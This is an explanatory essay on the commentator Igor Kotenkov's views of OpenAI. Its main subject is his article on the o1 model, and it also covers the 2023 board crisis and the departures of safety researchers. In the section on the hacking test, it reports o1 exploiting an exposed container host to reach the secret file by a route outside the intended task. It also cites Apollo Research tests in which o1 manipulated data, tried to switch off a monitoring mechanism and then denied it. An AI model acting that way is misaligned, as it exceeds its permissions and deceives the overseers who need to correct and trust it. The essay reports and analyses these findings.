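# Igor Kotenkov's commentary on OpenAI

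## Igor Kotenkov, his channel and the company it follows

Igor Kotenkov writes Сиолошная (handle seeallochnaya), a Russian-language channel on the messaging service Telegram. He says it covers artificial intelligence and modern technologies, and he pays particular attention to OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT. He also writes long articles that explain new AI systems to readers without a technical background.

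OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. It soon needed far more money than donations could bring in, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment and pay investors a capped return. The nonprofit kept control, and its board could dismiss the company's chief executive, as it did with Altman in November 2023. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it through the power to appoint its directors.

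OpenAI's stated mission has always been to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This test is economic, so a system could pass it without being conscious or thinking as people do. The Charter has no procedure for measuring "most". For years the definition also mattered commercially, because the nonprofit board was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and the licences held by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, covered only technology developed before that point.

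### The o1 article and four kinds of statement

This account of Kotenkov's views rests on one article about OpenAI's o1 model, *Why OpenAI's New GPT Isn't Hype*, read in a machine-translated copy on prog.world. His Telegram posts and his articles on Habr, a Russian technology site, could not be read, and no dated source was found for his profession or for the channel's age and audience. The copy has no author's name or date. The evidence that Kotenkov wrote it is the last line, where the writer invites readers to subscribe to "my TG channel Sioloshnaya". It was probably written between September 2024, when OpenAI released the first versions of o1, and that November's US presidential election, which the writer treats as still to come.

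o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Kotenkov assumes very little knowledge of such things. When he comes to a hacking test that OpenAI had set the model, he first explains how hacking competitions work and what a container is (a virtual computer, in his gloss), and he warns that the detailed safety results are not very interesting for the average reader. He jokes a good deal, too. By his own account he had somehow reached a rate of one longread about neural networks a week.

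Much of what any commentator publishes about a company is other people's information, not his own opinion. A relayed claim is one Kotenkov passes on from a company, a news outlet or another author. An explanation is his account of how something works. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so events can prove it wrong. A judgement is his own assessment, such as how much a release matters or whether a company behaved well.

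Near the end of his o1 article, Kotenkov reports that OpenAI regards o1 as a separate family from the models behind ChatGPT. He also reports rumours that GPT-5, whose code name had leaked as "Orion", was due by the second quarter of 2025. He is relaying both claims, but OpenAI stands behind only the first. The rumour was wrong. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Kotenkov chose to repeat the rumour but labelled it as one, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed forecast of his.

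He then explains why the next model might disappoint. A new number in the GPT series usually means a larger model, trained for longer, with better results. But a model that large needs an enormous amount of training text, and there may not be enough. Kotenkov's solution is to have o1, or a successor, generate much of the training data for the next model, which could then help to train the one after it. He compares this to a flywheel. Besides explaining how the process would work, he forecasts that OpenAI's next model would depend on it. He names no source for the forecast, so a reader cannot tell whether he worked it out himself or picked it up from press reports.

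His other forecast was that the full version of o1 would come, "perhaps", after the election or after more safety checks. OpenAI released it on December 5, 2024, a month after the vote. That fits the forecast, but the forecast was so loose that it could hardly have been wrong.

Kotenkov calls o1 "just an early experiment". He thinks the researchers have only begun to work with the method and still have mistakes to make, and that simple changes could still improve parts of the training. He does not attribute these views to OpenAI, and they are more modest about o1 than a reader might expect from the article's title.

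In the English translation on prog.world, Kotenkov writes that once the flywheel is running at full speed, "the end for humans let's finally start living!" The two halves of the quotation make no sense together. Most likely Kotenkov had struck out the first half in the Russian, a common joke online, and the copy lost the strikethrough. Anyone quoting only the English could present a joke about human extinction as a forecast.

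## How he reads OpenAI's releases and its talk of AGI

Kotenkov was writing about OpenAI's models well before o1. In March 2023 he and the blogger Pavel Komarovsky published a widely read Habr article on GPT-4, whose title translates as *GPT-4: What the New Neural Network Has Learned, and Why It's a Little Creepy*. He also comments on new models in Сиолошная. The judgements assessed below all come from his article on o1.

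### Whether o1 was a real advance

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) led with three results. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It placed among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematical olympiad. It was also more accurate than people with doctorates on GPQA, a set of hard questions in physics, biology and chemistry.

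Kotenkov was impressed, writing in the article on prog.world, "So, there is progress, and significant progress." He sees a pattern in research on what language models can't do. Researchers devise a task that current models fail and conclude that the models cannot plan or think, then three to five months later a new generation solves it. His example is a problem from a paper discussed at that year's Association for Computational Linguistics conference. He says the full o1 almost always solves it.

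He can't have checked this himself, because the full o1 was, as he notes, "not yet available to us". The claim probably came from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who posted much the same thing on the day of the announcement. Brown was answering Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who had asked in his keynote at the conference whether language models can reason and plan. If the claim did come from Brown, Kotenkov's example against the sceptics was a single problem picked by an employee of the company selling the model.

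Kambhampati's group soon ran a much larger test on o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI had released, using puzzles about how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles. When the group disguised them by swapping the key words for unrelated ones, which leaves the logic unchanged, the score fell to 52.8%. Earlier models had solved almost none of the disguised puzzles. So Kotenkov was right that there had been significant progress, but his remark that "suddenly everything is solved" was an exaggeration in September 2024. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since.

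OpenAI's own figures also need some care, as the AIME result shows. With one attempt at each of the exam's 15 questions, o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers. The average rose to 12.5 when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts per question. It reached 13.9 only when OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per question and used a scoring program to choose among them. The claim about the top 500 students rests on the 13.9 figure, although students get only one attempt.

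The version people could use, o1-preview, was weaker still, ranking in the 62nd percentile on Codeforces rather than the 89th. Kotenkov does warn his readers about this gap, reminding them that they have only the preview and "mini" versions, which at that point could not open documents or images, use a calculator or run code.

A headline score for GPT-4 had shrunk in a similar way. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI put the model around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated US bar exam. Eric Martínez re-examined the figure in 2024 and found that it relied on comparisons with people who sat the exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, and repeat takers score worse than the usual candidates. Against a July group, he put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays.

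The best evidence for Kotenkov's view of o1 came from outside OpenAI. He wrote that he was waiting for competitors to catch up, and then for open models. In January 2025, about four months after o1 was announced, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It scored close to o1 in mathematics and programming. A second company had got similar gains from training a model to reason at length, which is hard to explain if o1 was hype.

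### How the flywheel forecast fared

Kotenkov expected o1 or its successor to generate much of the training data for OpenAI's next large model. He may well have got the idea from the press. In August 2024 The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI was using the system that became o1 to produce data for Orion.

He was cautious about how good that next model would be, writing that at the level of GPT-5 the gain in skill could be quite different from earlier jumps, for better or worse. His caution proved justified when OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 and Altman himself warned that it would not top the benchmarks.

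The forecast about training data was more accurate. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *GPT-5 arrives*. At the launch, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had trained it using data made by earlier OpenAI models. He described the beginnings of a loop in which each generation helps improve the next, nearly the same as Kotenkov's flywheel. Kotenkov had also said that such data would make up a significant portion of the total, but OpenAI has not published the share.

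### The hacking test

Kotenkov's most detailed passage on safety is about the hacking test. OpenAI had asked o1 to break into a program running in a container and retrieve a secret line of text from a file. A fault kept the container from starting, so the model had nothing to attack.

The model first guessed that the problem was with DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, and scanned the network. Someone had mistakenly exposed the program that managed all the containers in the experiment, and the scan found it. The model used this program to list the containers, found the broken one and tried to work out why it would not start. When that failed, it launched a new copy with an altered command. The new container printed the contents of the file instead of running the program that o1 was supposed to hack.

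Kotenkov calls the episode an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources. This interpretation comes from OpenAI, which explained the episode in almost the same terms in its system card for o1, the report on its safety tests. But OpenAI also called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, whereas Kotenkov finds it "slightly creepy". He adds that nobody had asked the model to do this, though nobody had strictly forbidden it.

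That last remark is fair. The model broke no explicit rule, and a human error had made its workaround possible, so the test is weak evidence that o1 had a general drive to acquire resources. It does show that a model with a goal and tools may abandon the intended task when another route is easier.

He then reassures his readers that language models are not yet sophisticated enough to plot against people, break something on purpose and then lie about it. This was too confident even then, because the same system card included tests by Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems. In one role-play, o1-preview manipulated data to make its actions look acceptable to characters labelled as its developers. In December 2024 Apollo reported that the full o1 had sometimes tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism during tests, and had usually denied it when questioned.

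In Kotenkov's defence, Apollo's prompts had given the model its goal, and the developers it deceived were fictional and lacked powers that real developers have, such as rewriting the prompt. The tests therefore don't show o1 plotting against anyone outside a staged scenario. But his claim was about what such systems can do, and on that the evidence went against him within three months.

He is less optimistic about control. "But right now we do not fully control their behavior," he writes on prog.world, and he points out that language models now generate and check even the data they learn from. A few paragraphs later, he welcomes the same practice as the flywheel. A model that helps produce training data for the next one can pass on its faults along with its skills, and he doesn't say how OpenAI would catch those faults.

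### OpenAI's talk of AGI

OpenAI's public claims have grown much bolder since that article. On July 25, 2026, Altman told a podcast that we are now arguably in the singularity, the point at which AI is supposed to start transforming the world faster than people can follow. K-News reported the remark in Russian in *Генеральный директор OpenAI утверждает, что мы находимся «в сингулярности» в области ИИ* (2026). In September the company said it had come 80% of the way to AGI, according to Time's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026). Kotenkov wrote his o1 article before both claims, so it doesn't include his view of them.

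Kotenkov's enthusiasm for o1 doesn't by itself show what he thinks about AGI. Whether AGI is near, whether OpenAI knows how to build it, and whether OpenAI can be trusted to handle it well are separate questions, and the flywheel bears mainly on the second. Even a working flywheel could stop producing gains before reaching the Charter's standard for AGI, and Kotenkov gave no date for AGI when he described the process.

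## Where he stood on the 2023 board crisis and the safety departures

Kotenkov's position on these events is unknown. His o1 article, as copied on prog.world, mentions neither the board crisis nor the departures, and no post of his about them has turned up. The article mentions Altman only in a joke caption, which credits a picture of o1 getting ready for its hacking competition to Altman's personal archive. The joke doesn't show what Kotenkov thinks of Altman as a leader.

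Anyone who took sides in November 2023 had little evidence, because the board gave almost no details. Most of the useful information came out over the next two years.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17 the nonprofit board dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid" with it, as Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chairman, and he resigned within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company for two days, and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, ran it for the next two. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. By November 22 Altman had a deal to return under a new board that kept only Adam D'Angelo from the old one.

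### Authority, reasons and competence

Arguments about Altman's dismissal often conflate whether the board had the authority to dismiss him, whether it had good reason to, and whether it handled the dismissal competently. Someone could think the board had both the authority and a good reason, and still think it handled the dismissal badly.

The easiest question to settle is whether the board had the authority to fire Sam Altman. Four of the six directors made the decision, and WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their discretion.

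The directors' reasons are harder to judge. The board said in its public announcement, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, that Altman's lack of candour had hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, told staff that the firing was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", according to Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* The directors' duty was to that mission, not to investors, and they could hardly fulfil it if the chief executive misled them. But within days Sutskever said he regretted his part and signed the staff letter.

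Helen Toner, another of the four, gave the first detailed account in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had hidden his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund from them and given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Mind.ua's *‘He pissed everyone off’* recounts that two executives had brought the board documented complaints of lying and manipulation.

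Altman's supporters had a serious case too. Brockman said he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (2023). The day after the dismissal, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that it resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices. The employees who signed the letter complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests.

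WilmerHale took a position between the two sides. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, cited the review in reply to Toner, but she also describes a loss of trust. She and the new board disagree mainly about whether it justified dismissing Altman. The new board published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the complaints.

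In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. The testimony makes it hard to argue that the board acted on a whim, but it also shows that the case against Altman relied heavily on second-hand information.

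Most of the evidence on the board's competence counts against it. WilmerHale found that the board had rushed, given key partners no warning and not let Altman respond. Sutskever conceded to staff at the time that the removal was not ideal, and in 2025 he blamed the haste on the directors' inexperience. The board also misjudged its choice of interim chief executive. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Murati spent her two days in the job pushing to bring Altman back.

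Toner said the directors acted in secret because Altman would have tried to undermine the board if he had known what was coming. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why they told staff so little afterwards.

The letter from employees in revolt is good evidence that the board had lost the company's support, but much weaker evidence about whether Altman had been honest with the directors. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a fortune.

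### The Q* story

On November 22, 2023, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The story linked the warning to a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level math problems. Reuters had not seen the letter. As ForkLog noted, Reuters' anonymous sources described the letter as one item in a long list of grievances.

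The Verge, a technology news site, soon contradicted that report, citing a source who said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Altman later called the original report an "unfortunate leak", according to The Decoder, which took this as indirect confirmation that the project existed.

Q*, the project at the centre of the rumour, did exist. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed it "Strawberry", and it led to o1, the model that impressed Kotenkov. The project was important, but the claim that it contributed to Altman's removal still rests on anonymous sources, and WilmerHale's findings are evidence against it.

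### The safety departures

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote in a series of posts that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its members into other groups.

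Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for losing both leaders of a team at once, but Leike's exit is better evidence of neglected safety than Sutskever's. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, which might have ended his time at OpenAI whatever the company's safety record. On leaving, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. Only Leike gave specific reasons for leaving. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation came as a shock.

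When OpenAI set up the team, it publicly pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to the work, as Fortune (2024) noted. The team never received that share, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*. So there was a dispute over resources, one of those reasons, and it also supports Leike's broader complaint because the resources were for safety research.

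Breaking up the team had some merit, as Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Safety researchers who sit with the people building a model may have more influence over what the company ships. But work on systems that don't exist yet could lose priority to the next launch, and Leike said something close to this had already happened.

The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to the shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may not have read them closely, but he was responsible for them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees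 from them. While the terms were in force, a former employee's silence or warm farewell was weak evidence that they had no complaint.

Kotenkov's o1 article came out a few months after these events. On prog.world, he writes that OpenAI tests the safety of every major release. The checks range from how easily a user can make a model swear to whether it could spread and survive without human help. He adds that o1 is better at ignoring provocation and following OpenAI's rules because it reasons before answering. Kotenkov doesn't present this as an answer to Leike, and it isn't one. Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for future generations of models, and a company can neglect that work even if it tests each new product carefully.
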